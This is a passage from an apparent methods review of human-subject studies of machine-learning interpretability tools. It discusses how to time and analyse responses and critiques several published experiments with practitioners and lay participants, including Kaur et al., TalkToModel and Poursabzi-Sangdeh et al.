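| One more repetition of the input terms | 2.1 to 2.4 slower | 0.9 to 1.9 slower |

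The number of new concepts, and whether they had names, significantly affected response time in both versions of both studies. Repeated terms had a significant effect in only one version of one study. These results are useful to algorithm designers. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method tries to reduce overlap between rules, but Lage and colleagues suggest paying more attention to length and new concepts.

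Both teams were surprised that naming a concept slowed people down. A name makes a rule shorter, but the reader has to find the name's definition on another line. Highlighting the relevant lines might remove this disadvantage, though neither team tested that.

The exact number of seconds is less certain than the general pattern. In each version of Lage and colleagues' study, only six questions used ten-line decision sets, so one awkward question could noticeably change the estimated effect of length. Both teams excluded people who failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who could already do the task.

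Complexity had little effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effects, and Narayanan and colleagues found only a few, in different directions. In their medicine version, longer decision sets lowered accuracy and more new concepts raised it. Both teams think their instructions led people to spend longer on hard questions instead of making more mistakes.

Response times and accuracy also varied with the type of question. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation and produced more mistakes, so they were clearly harder. Checking a recommendation took 4 to 16 seconds longer than forward simulation, but people tended to be more accurate. This combination doesn't show which task was harder, especially since people checking a recommendation had a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

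### What to time

A researcher can measure how long people take to read the model, answer questions, or do both. Narayanan and colleagues timed both together, from when a question appeared until the participant submitted an answer. This was reasonable because every question came with a new decision set.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) also measured a single total time, which covered learning to use a model and making two predictions with it. The study compared five rule-based methods, with one model for each, using 70 undergraduates in a machine-learning class, 66 of whom passed a screening question. Students took less than half as long with Wang's method as with two older methods, CBA and Ripper.

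Its models were also much smaller, averaging 10 conditions compared with 35 for CBA and 23 for Ripper. The advantage may have come mostly from having less to read, but a single total isn't enough to tell. Wang also reports no significance test for the times.

The number of questions can decide which format has the shorter total. Suppose format A takes 60 seconds to read and 10 seconds per question, while format B takes 20 seconds to read and 25 per question:

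| Questions | Total time with A | Total time with B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 3 | 90 seconds | 95 seconds |
| 10 | 160 seconds | 270 seconds |

A study with two questions would favour B, but anyone who uses the model regularly would be better off with A. Researchers can separate reading time from answering time by showing the model alone, with a button to continue, before the first question. Some people will click straight through and read the model later, so it is best to report the total time as well.

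Comparisons with a no-interpretation condition need the same care, because reading takes time even when the text is clear. In *Less or More* (2025), people took longer to act on AI recommendations that came with explanations. Structured explanations that were always visible added less than half as much time as unstructured ones. The measured time also depends on when timing starts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) displayed explanations word by word and started timing once the whole text had appeared, so its measure left out any reading people did before then.

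### Choosing models by response time

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used response times to search for models that are easy to use. They first trained hundreds of decision trees that were accurate enough. Machine-learning researchers then answered eight questions about one tree, and an algorithm used their average time to choose the next tree to test. The search ran for ten rounds, with seven people for an income dataset and nine for a mushroom dataset.

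Response times fell over the ten rounds. The search ended on small trees with short paths for the mushroom data and on trees that used few features for the income data. This suggests that no single measure of simplicity is best for every dataset, but with so few people the differences in response time were not statistically significant.

Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because the same people saw the trees one after another. To check this, Lage and colleagues had one person take the same quiz ten times. The last attempt was only about two seconds faster than the first, which the researchers considered small compared with the differences between trees. But one person's times don't show how much others improve. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, participants sped up once they knew the first explanations. Testing everyone on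 the first tree again at the end, with new questions, would be a stronger check.

The score that guided the search depended only on time, so careless answers could easily have improved it. This probably did not happen much, since accuracy stayed above 85%. Anyone who copies the method should still set a minimum accuracy in advance.

### Skewed times and logarithms

Response times are usually skewed because a few people take several minutes to answer. Those few can strongly affect the mean, so ranking by the mean can give the reverse order of ranking by the median. In an online pilot for the same 2018 study, 33 people used one tree and 24 used another. The first tree had a slightly higher mean time (31.6 seconds against 30.9) but a lower median (26.9 against 30.3), though both differences were well within the margin of error.

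In a made-up example, eight practitioners each answer one question using a tree and a matched question using a rule list. All the answers are correct.

| Person | Tree (seconds) | List (seconds) | List ÷ tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |
| B | 24 | 33 | 1.38 |
| C | 25 | 40 | 1.60 |
| D | 30 | 42 | 1.40 |
| E | 32 | 44 | 1.38 |
| F | 36 | 54 | 1.50 |
| G | 40 | 60 | 1.50 |
| H | 320 | 200 | 0.63 |
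| Mean | 65.9 | 62.9 | |

Seven of the eight people were slower with the list, but the mean time was 3 seconds shorter with it because person H was so much faster. A paired t-test on the times in seconds finds no evidence of a difference (p = 0.86).

To analyse the same data on a log scale, the researcher takes the logarithm of each time and subtracts each person's value for the tree from their value for the list. Each difference is the logarithm of a ratio, because log(30) − log(20) = log(30/20). The average difference is 0.274, and e^0.274 = 1.31, so people typically took 31% longer with the list, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 70%.

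A paired t-test on the logarithms gives p = 0.04, but a sign-flip test gives p = 0.07, so the evidence from eight people is only modest.

A researcher who wants to know which format is easier for a typical person should use the ratio. Total time matters more to a company that pays for its staff's time on the task, and it really was longer with the tree.

The choice of scale can also decide whether an effect seems to differ between groups. In an example from *To transform or not to transform* (Lo and Andrews, 2015), younger adults take 600 milliseconds in one condition and 700 in another, while older adults take 780 and 910. Older adults slow down by more milliseconds (130 against 100), but both groups slow down by the same proportion. Similarly, if practitioners take 30 seconds with a tree and 36 with a rule list, and novices take 60 and 72, the rule list adds twice as many seconds for novices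 but slows both groups by 20%. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

When each person answers several questions, researchers can fit a mixed-effects model to the logarithm of response time, with the same terms for people and questions as in the accuracy model. If the coefficient for format is b, the ratio of typical times between formats is e^b. Lo and Andrews recommend a generalised mixed model for estimating effects in seconds, because it allows for skewed times without transforming them.

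### Idle periods

A participant who takes ten minutes over a question may have answered the door. Researchers have used quite different rules for such cases:

| Study | Who was excluded for timing |
|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | One person who took more than ten minutes on a question |
| Lage and colleagues, 2019 | Six people who took more than five minutes on a question |
| Swaroop and colleagues | People who took less than three seconds on at least three questions, or much longer on one question than on the rest |

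A fixed cut-off can itself create a difference in mean times. In the example above, a five-minute limit would remove person H's time with the tree (320 seconds) but keep H's time with the list (200 seconds), giving means of 30 seconds for the tree and 63 for the list. Removing both of H's times would lower the list's mean to 43 seconds. When each person uses both formats, it is better to remove both of a person's times if either exceeds the limit.

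*Humans, Machine Learning, and Language Models in Union* (2025) excluded people who took at least 100 minutes over the whole survey, then rescaled each remaining person's times to run from 0 to 1. This removes differences in overall speed, but one idle period can compress a person's other times into a narrow range. For example, times of 20, 30, 40 and 320 seconds would become 0, 0.03, 0.07 and 1.

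The best evidence of an idle period is a record of when the participant left the browser window. As with other exclusions, researchers should set the rule for idle periods in advance and report the results with and without applying it.

### Wrong answers and unfinished answers

Narayanan's team and the two teams led by Lage treated wrong answers differently. The analyses of the decision-set experiments included response times only for correct answers, while the 2018 search used each person's average time. Leaving out wrong answers removes many guesses, but it can also make a hard format look fast.

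Suppose half the participants are strong readers and half are weak ones:

| | Strong readers | Weak readers | Mean, all answers | Mean, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 30 seconds, right | 60 seconds, right | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| List | 35 seconds, right | 70 seconds, wrong | 52.5 seconds | 35 seconds |

Everyone is slower with the list, but averaging the times for only correct answers makes the list look faster because it excludes the weak readers' wrong answers. The main analysis should therefore usually include all answers, with the times for correct answers reported alongside. In a within-participants study, researchers can also compare the times of people who answered correctly with both formats, though this leaves out people who found one format too hard.

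Answers that a limit cuts off need different treatment. If someone is still working when a 60-second limit ends, we know only that they needed more than 60 seconds. Statisticians call such a value censored, and *Estimating Dynamic Signals From Trial Data With Censored Values* notes that they are common when an experiment limits the response window.

Suppose six people would take 20, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90 seconds to answer a question, an average of 50. With a 60-second limit, the four who finish average 35 seconds. Counting the other two as 60 raises the average only to 43, but the median is then still correct at 45 seconds, because fewer than half the times are missing.

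Event history analysis, also called survival analysis, uses censored times without treating them as exact response times. Panis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, recommend it for response times in general. The researcher divides time into intervals and calculates, for each one, the chance that a person who has not yet answered will answer during it. If 10 of 20 people answer in the first 30 seconds and 6 of the other 10 answer in the next 30, the chances are 50% and 60%. Both denominators, 20 and 10, include the four people who never finish.

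This method can't correct for people who guess just before the limit, because their guesses are recorded as ordinary answers. Researchers should check whether many answers arrive in the last few seconds and whether those answers are less accurate than the rest. If so, the limit has probably affected the accuracy scores as well as the times.

### Reading time and accuracy together

The table below shows what to conclude about one format compared with another. "No meaningful difference" means that the formats passed an equivalence test.

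| | More accurate | No meaningful difference in accuracy | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Easier to use | Easier to use, unless people were mostly guessing with both formats | Unclear: people may have hurried or given up |
| No meaningful difference in time | Easier to use | About equally easy for these questions | Harder to use |
| Slower | Unclear: people may have taken more care | Harder to use, or simply longer to read | Harder to use |

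## What studies with practitioners have found

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports that practitioners with interpretability tools answered fewer questions correctly than those without, and concludes that such tools can impair understanding. The difference is probably real, but the control group had more help than that conclusion suggests.

### Four tools and a control group

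The 119 participants studied a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They explored it in an online notebook, where they could run code, and answered questions in a linked survey. Kaur and colleagues recruited them through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists, and paid each a $25 gift card. Anyone who rated their machine-learning experience as at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 7 could take part. On average, participants had practised machine learning for about 40 months.

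Each participant saw only one of five versions. Two had ready-made charts. In one, the charts came from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the charts show the model itself. In the other, they came from applying SHAP, a feature-attribution method, to a black-box model. Two more versions put similar charts inside interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool. The control version had a model but no built-in interpretability tool.

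All participants answered the same five multiple-choice questions. They had to say which feature they would remove, which ages made a high income most likely, what the model predicted for one person, why it was wrong about another, and which change would reverse a prediction.

| Condition | People | Correct | Minutes | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
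| GAM charts | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Kaur and colleagues registered their hypotheses and tests in advance. They used an analysis of variance, which tests whether any of the group averages differ, and found differences in both accuracy and time (p < 0.01 for each). They then compared every pair of groups with Tukey's test, which allows for the number of comparisons. The control group was significantly slower and more accurate than each of the other four, which did not differ significantly from one another on either measure. The researchers had expected participants to spend longer and answer more accurately with the interactive tools, but participants did neither.

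### Scores no better than guessing

Each question had five options. One was accurate, one was accurate and also easy to reach by a common rule of thumb, two were plausible but wrong, and one was simply wrong. Kaur and colleagues counted the first two as correct, so random guessing would average 40%.

The four tool groups together answered 199 of 470 questions correctly, or 42.3% (95% confidence interval about 38% to 46%), which is no better than guessing. The control group did clearly better than guessing, with 74 correct answers out of 125, or 59.2%. Corrected for guessing, the scores suggest that people knew about 32% of the answers in the control group and 4% in the tool groups.

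The tool users' scores also varied from person to person about as much as they would from guessing, with a standard deviation of 20 points compared with 22 for guessing on five questions. If some people had understood the tools well while the rest guessed, the scores would have been more spread out.

The published counts also show which kinds of option people chose:

| Option | Expected from guessing | Tool groups | Control group |
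|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Plausible and accurate | 20% | 17% | 4% |
| Plausible but wrong (two options) | 40% | 43% | 35% |
| Simply wrong | 20% | 15% | 6% |

Tool users chose the accurate option more often than guessing would predict, and the simply wrong option less often. If the answers are independent, the p-value for this departure from random guessing is about 0.002. Some users evidently knew something, but not enough to raise the overall score much.

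### Did people settle for plausible answers?

Kaur and colleagues explain the result with bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for a good-enough option instead of looking for the best one. On this account, a clear chart makes people feel they understand, so they stop looking and choose whatever seems plausible.

The answers give this account little support. Tool users chose one of the three plausible options 59.6% of the time, close to the 60% expected from guessing. The control group chose one only 39% of the time, mainly because it chose the accurate option so often. Of the control group's wrong answers, 86% were plausible ones, compared with 74% for tool users. If the tools had drawn people towards plausible mistakes, we would expect tool users to have the higher percentage.

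Kaur and colleagues found a significant difference between the five groups in the types of answer people chose, and they describe it as large (Cramér's V = 0.47). That effect size is calculated for 119 observations, but the test used 595 answers, which gives 0.21. The test also treats five answers from one person as independent.

The effort ratings only partly fit the account. As predicted, people with ready-made charts reported less effort than the control group. People with the interactive tools reported at least as much effort as the control group and used as many hints, yet scored no better than people with charts. Kaur and colleagues suggest that these participants fell back on rules of thumb because the tools were exhausting. Participants' comments, including complaints about too many colours, buttons and clicks, support this explanation, but the researchers proposed it after seeing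 the results.

### What the control group had

The control group also had interpretations. Its notebook included code that listed the most important features and calculated how predictions changed with each feature, but participants had to plot those changes themselves from a table of raw numbers. The notebook also linked to a package for explaining single predictions. For the question about what the model predicted for one person, the tool groups immediately saw a chart of that prediction, while the control group had to click on the hint to see it.

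The experiment therefore compared finished interpretations with ones that people had to assemble, which makes the differences in time and hints hard to interpret. Finding and running code takes longer than looking at a chart, and people will ask for more hints when a hint contains the chart they need. Kaur and colleagues also say it was particularly hard to record time in a way that included the exploration people did before answering.

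Dropouts could also have affected the comparison. The researchers added help to the control condition because they worried that many people would give up. If the people who quit that condition were mostly careless, the control group's score is too high. The final groups were similar in size, but that doesn't rule this out.

The control group, who had to work out their own interpretations, answered these five questions more accurately than the tool groups, who received them ready-made. The difference was 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 24. Dropout could explain it. But people in the control group also read documentation and wrote code far more often, which may have made them look more carefully at the results. They may also have tested some answers directly by running the model.

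Practitioners scored about 42% with each of four well-known tools, which is probably the most useful result for a company choosing one. To find out why, a future study could give all participants the same finished charts and ask half of them to also write code. Adding a group with no charts, code or hints would test whether the interpretations helped at all.

### Reading a chart and noticing a fault

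The 2024 experiment followed up *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study in which Kaur, Nori and colleagues examined how data scientists used GAM and SHAP charts. They first watched 11 people at a large technology company explore the same census data, six with GAM charts and five with SHAP.

The researchers had built six problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age. Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem, but participants noticed only 2.5 of the six on average. Ten of the 11 participants doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would still work, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. Noticing these two problems doesn't depend much on reading a chart closely. The other four problems were faults in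 the data, such as the false ages and duplicate job categories, and participants noticed these only 11 times out of a possible 44.

Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". However, nobody did the task without a tool, so the tools may have helped people find faults they would otherwise have missed.

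In a larger survey, 197 data scientists answered four scored questions about charts, such as which feature was third most important "according to the explanation system". Each person saw GAM or SHAP charts, either normal or with the feature names swapped so that the least important features appeared to matter most. The whole survey took an average of 44 minutes.

Participants answered significantly more accurately with GAM charts than with SHAP charts, and with more confidence and less effort. The researchers planned 40 comparisons and did not correct for multiple comparisons, but the GAM advantage is unlikely to be a false positive because it appeared on all three measures in both the normal and scrambled versions.

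Scrambling the names made no significant difference to accuracy, which is unsurprising because the answer key came from the charts. People had less confidence in the model when its charts were scrambled, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions or to rate it as less ready to deploy. Across all four versions, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score on charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% did so for charts of the whole model. Asking them only which bar was longest would not have revealed this.

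The two studies found opposite correlations between confidence and accuracy. In the 2020 study, people who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). In the 2024 study, people who were more confident in their answers were less accurate (−0.25). But the 2024 figure combines all five groups, and the control group was more accurate and less confident than the others. The negative correlation could come from these differences between groups, even if confident people did just as well as others within each group.

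### Typing a question instead of searching a dashboard

In a system called TalkToModel, a user types a question about a model, a language model translates the question into a short program, and the system runs the program and reports the result in a sentence. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular point-and-click tool.

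The participants were 45 healthcare workers, almost all with no machine-learning training, and 13 machine-learning professionals with at least graduate-level coursework. Each person answered five questions about a diabetes-prediction model with one tool and five similar questions with the other, after a tutorial on each tool. The researchers randomised the order of the tools, the question sets and the questions.

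Slack and colleagues report accuracy only for questions that people completed, leaving out those marked "could not determine". The last column counts these answers as not correct:

| Group and tool | Questions completed | Correct, of those completed | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
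| Professionals, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Professionals, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. The paper names no statistical test for accuracy or time, but the totals are enough to check accuracy. A paired t-test on all questions would give p below 0.02 for both groups, regardless of how the correct answers were distributed among each group's members, so the difference in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance.

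It is less clear whether TalkToModel helped people understand the model. One question asked for the three most important features for people over 30 with a body mass index above 35. TalkToModel users could type this in almost word for word and copy the reply, while dashboard users had to find the right page, choose the right settings and read a chart. Two questions about the most important features caused nearly half the mistakes made with the dashboard, and Slack and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the number of steps. The study is good evidence that people can get facts about a model faster and more reliably by asking for them, but it didn't test whether they could then predict what the model would do.

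The answer key may also be flawed. TalkToModel tries several attribution methods and uses the one that best matches the model. If the dashboard ranked features by another method, the correct answers to some questions could differ between the two tools. The researchers say both tools could answer every question, but a replication should check each answer in both.

The professionals were less enthusiastic than their scores suggest. Only seven of the 13 said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, and one wrote, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself". This preference is reasonable for someone who has to check a model, because a sentence gives them less to check than a chart or table does.

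### Adding explanations one at a time

Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, tested whether several explanations are better than one. Their 30 participants were mostly university students, over half of them in the third year of a bachelor's degree. The participants judged whether a random forest had correctly predicted which hospital patients with COVID-19 would develop a kidney injury. The forest was wrong about six of the 12 patients.

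For each patient, participants first saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The second screen added a chart of how the prediction would change with the most important feature. The third added a similar chart for another feature and a second attribution. Participants answered the same question on every screen:

| | First screen | Third screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52.2% | 65.8% |
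| "Definitely" yes or no | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| "I don't know" | 12.8% | 5.2% |

The gain of 13.6 points is significant in both a t-test (p = 0.002) and a Wilcoxon test (p = 0.004), which uses ranks instead of the raw differences. Baniecki and colleagues compared the averages for the 12 patients rather than the scores of the 30 participants. The result gives some reason to expect the same participants to improve on similar cases, but the tests don't measure how much the benefit varies from person to person.

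Some of the gain came from people who stopped answering "I don't know". Among those who answered yes or no, accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. Part of that rise could have come from thinking about each patient three times, since no group saw the first screen again without new charts.

The choice of patients probably also favoured the third screen. Three experts reviewed all the explanations for 24 patients, and the researchers kept the 12 patients on which the experts agreed most. For these patients, the full set of charts probably makes one answer clear. With a random selection, extra charts might help less or confuse people more. Even among the chosen patients, accuracy fell for one when the second screen appeared and for another when the third did. Fifteen of the 21 people who commented on drawbacks mentioned the effort of analysing so many explanations.

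### Why the results differ

Practitioners had similar scores with dashboards in both studies, at 41% to 42% with the interactive tools in the 2024 experiment and 46% with the dashboard in the TalkToModel study. They did better with TalkToModel, which is also interactive, because it removed the work of finding the right chart. Nobody has compared TalkToModel with writing code, the control condition in the 2024 experiment, so we don't know which would lead to more correct answers.

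The questions also required different amounts of reasoning. TalkToModel could directly answer each question in its study, such as how many patients were wrongly predicted to have diabetes. In the 2020 survey, people only had to read values from a chart. In the 2024 experiment, they had to explain why a prediction was wrong, which no chart states directly. A tool that makes facts easy to find will do very well on questions that ask for those facts, but may make little difference on questions that ask for an explanation.

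How long people looked at the explanations may matter too. Baniecki and colleagues planned about 45 minutes for 12 patients, or nearly four minutes each, and asked participants for a new judgement whenever a chart appeared. Tool users in the 2024 experiment spent less than a minute per question. This could explain why additional charts helped in the first study but dashboards of charts did not help in the second, though the participants, models and questions also differed.

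### Tools for language models

These studies used models with a few dozen features at most. Language models are much harder to describe, and researchers have rarely scored practitioners' answers about them. *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted TalkToModel to models that process language, and more recent tools are meant to show what happens inside such models.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the format comparisons in earlier sections. Researchers can find patterns of activity inside a language model that respond to particular concepts, such as colours. They usually use another language model to describe each pattern in a sentence, but these descriptions can be long and vague. The paper replaces them with a small formal language that has separate codes for exact text, for all forms of a word and for any word on a topic. A reader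 can therefore tell whether a pattern responds to the word "color" itself or to words such as "red" and "blue".

The formal descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that write sentences, and were about as accurate in automated tests. After having practitioners read both formats in balanced order, the researchers report that the formal one helps people build accurate mental models of the patterns. But each person saw only three patterns per format, so the result could depend heavily on which patterns the researchers chose.

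Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tested a tool that explains a language model with charts on three pages. The charts show which input words influenced the output, which kinds of task a prompt resembles, and how information passes through the model's layers. A second AI model explains each chart in plain language. Eighteen computer science undergraduates rated each page and answered three multiple-choice questions about it.

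The second and third pages received higher ratings than the first (p = 0.006), but the scores can't show whether the tool helped. Novices got 95% right, students with intermediate experience 98% and the most experienced 100%, which leaves almost no room for differences. No group used another tool or went without the AI explanations. Participants often relied on the person running the session for context, which may have raised their scores.

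Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between participants' experience and their scores (0.30, p = 0.23), and suggest that the tool reduced barriers for beginners. Easy questions would produce the same result. With 18 participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience may have mattered a good deal.

*Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026) describes a system that helps people predict how well language models will perform in different languages. Four people with experience in language processing and four undergraduates each answered five questions with the system and five with general chatbots. They rated the system higher, particularly for how well it justified its predictions. The undergraduates took 13.7 minutes per question with the system and 5.9 with the chatbots, while the experienced group took about ten minutes with either. The evidence on accuracy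 is weak, because it is only that five out of seven people said their predictions had improved. Comparing the participants' predictions with the models' real performance would be a much better test.

How people use a tool can be informative even when their test scores are inconclusive, as they were in the PatchLens study. In that study, 21 of the 32 people who used PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 who used the other tool. These were non-experts, but practitioners also need to try their own cases. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 philosophy graduate students use one of its techniques in a code notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but they struggled to design experiments that would show whether it was true of the model generally.

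This difficulty affects researchers too, because they rarely know the correct explanation of a language model's inner workings. One solution is to train the model to follow a known rule, as Zhong and colleagues did when they tested AI agents. Researchers could give practitioners such a model, ask them to work out its rule with or without an interpretability tool, and score how well they predict its outputs on new inputs.

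## What correct answers do and do not show

People can read an interpretation correctly but be unable to predict the model's output, or predict the output but use the model poorly. Researchers have tested for each problem separately, mostly with lay people.

### Reading an inaccurate interpretation correctly

Students who read Bastani and colleagues' rule list correctly could still have learned something false about the forest, because the list did not match it exactly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues measured how much inaccurate explanations affect people's predictions.

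Two hundred people recruited through Prolific saw curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Class A curves contained a peak and Class B curves a valley, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that decided the class, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

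Each person saw heatmaps at one level of correctness. At 100%, the highlight was centred on the peak or valley. At 70%, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered 70% of the peak or valley and some of the irrelevant curve beside it.

| Correctness of heatmap | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
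| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

The researchers planned five comparisons:

| Change in correctness | Change in accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −6.6 points (−14.8 to 1.7) | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | −14.6 points (−22.2 to −7.0) | Accuracy fell |
| 100% to 55% | −16.5 points (−24.0 to −9.0) | Accuracy fell |
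| 85% to 70% | −8.1 points (−14.2 to −1.9) | Accuracy fell |
| 70% to 55% | −1.9 points (−7.0 to 3.2) | Any fall was under 10 points |

The result is inconclusive because the true effect of that first step could be anything from a loss of nearly 15 points in accuracy to a slight gain. This is unfortunate, since real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about 15 points.

A non-inferiority test ruled out a loss of 10 points for the last step. But people at 70% correctness were only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make no difference. A steady decline that stops at the guessing rate would look the same. Accuracy fell by about 7 points and then 8, and another fall of that size would have taken it below 50%.

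The averages also combine two groups of people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, a score someone guessing would reach only 0.6% of the time. Many of the others stayed close to 50%, so the average of 69% describes neither group well. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

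More than half the study's participants scored below 80% even with a fully correct heatmap, so making it more faithful could not have helped them. They may have needed better instructions or a different format. The study can't show whether the shifted heatmaps misled people or just failed to help, because nobody did the task without a heatmap.

### Predicting a model without knowing its rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 mentioned local peaks or valleys. Thirty-one named something else, such as the overall trend, and six reported no pattern or described only the heatmap.

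People who predicted well could not always state the rule. Of the 23 who scored at least 80%, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of them may have recognised the pattern but struggled to put it into words. Others may have learned to associate certain shapes with each class without forming a rule.

At 85% correctness, 17 people named the right pattern, but only eight of them scored at least 80%. Some of the other nine may have understood less than their answers suggested, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

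People don't need to know a model's rule to anticipate its outputs on familiar kinds of input, but they do need it to decide whether the model will work on new data or whether it uses a feature it shouldn't. A question-answering study can test whether participants know the rule, without relying on written descriptions, by including inputs for which the true rule and a likely wrong one give different answers. For example, a curve could rise overall but have a valley in the highlighted region. Participants who think that rising curves belong to Class A would choose A, while those who know the rule would choose B.

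### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people who can predict a model's output also use the model well. In four experiments, 3,800 MTurk workers estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression, which predicts the price as a weighted sum of the apartment's features. The model used two features or eight, and its weights were visible or hidden. All versions made the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

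In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its predictions best (p < 0.001), so a question-answering study would have ranked this version first. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). Following it would have helped, because the model's predictions for ordinary apartments were more accurate than people's own estimates.

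Visible weights also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003).

The same problem appeared in the second and fourth experiments but not in the third, where people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. In the fourth, when people were warned about the unusual combination of rooms, there was no significant difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual.

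The researchers also suspected that guessing the model's prediction had anchored people to a high price. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out that question and the problem remained. In a pilot, before seeing the model's predictions, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights gave first estimates closer to those predictions. Learning how a model works may lead people to make estimates the way it does, which is unhelpful when the model is wrong.

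The participants were lay people using a single kind of model, and practitioners may get more from the same weights. The researchers themselves saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the three-bathroom apartment.

### Proxy tasks and real decisions

Buçinca and colleagues compared a prediction task with a decision task. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether an AI would judge that a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. In the other, people made that judgement themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. The explanation showed either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong a quarter of the time. About a third of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also used a simulated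 AI.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

Similar meals had no clear advantage over ingredients in the prediction scores, but people rejected bad advice more often when they saw similar meals (p = 0.01). Preferences also reversed between the tasks. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

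But this is weaker evidence against question-answering studies than it may seem. The two formats did not differ significantly in overall decision accuracy either, so the results of the two tasks differ only for cases where the AI was wrong, and each person saw about three of those per format.

The prediction task was also flawed because participants could see the true fat content. They could have matched about 75% of the AI's answers by assuming it was always right, but they matched 64%. A task in which the AI was wrong half the time, like Hase and Bansal's, would have been a fairer test of prediction.

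Buçinca and colleagues argue that people have to study an AI's explanations to predict its output, but can ignore them when making a decision of their own. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them pay closer attention. A think-aloud pilot could therefore lead researchers to overestimate how carefully people will read an interpretation at work.

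Explanations did help in the decision task. People were right 74% of the time with explanations, compared with 68% when they saw only the AI's recommendation (p = 0.02).

### Explanations for fraud analysts

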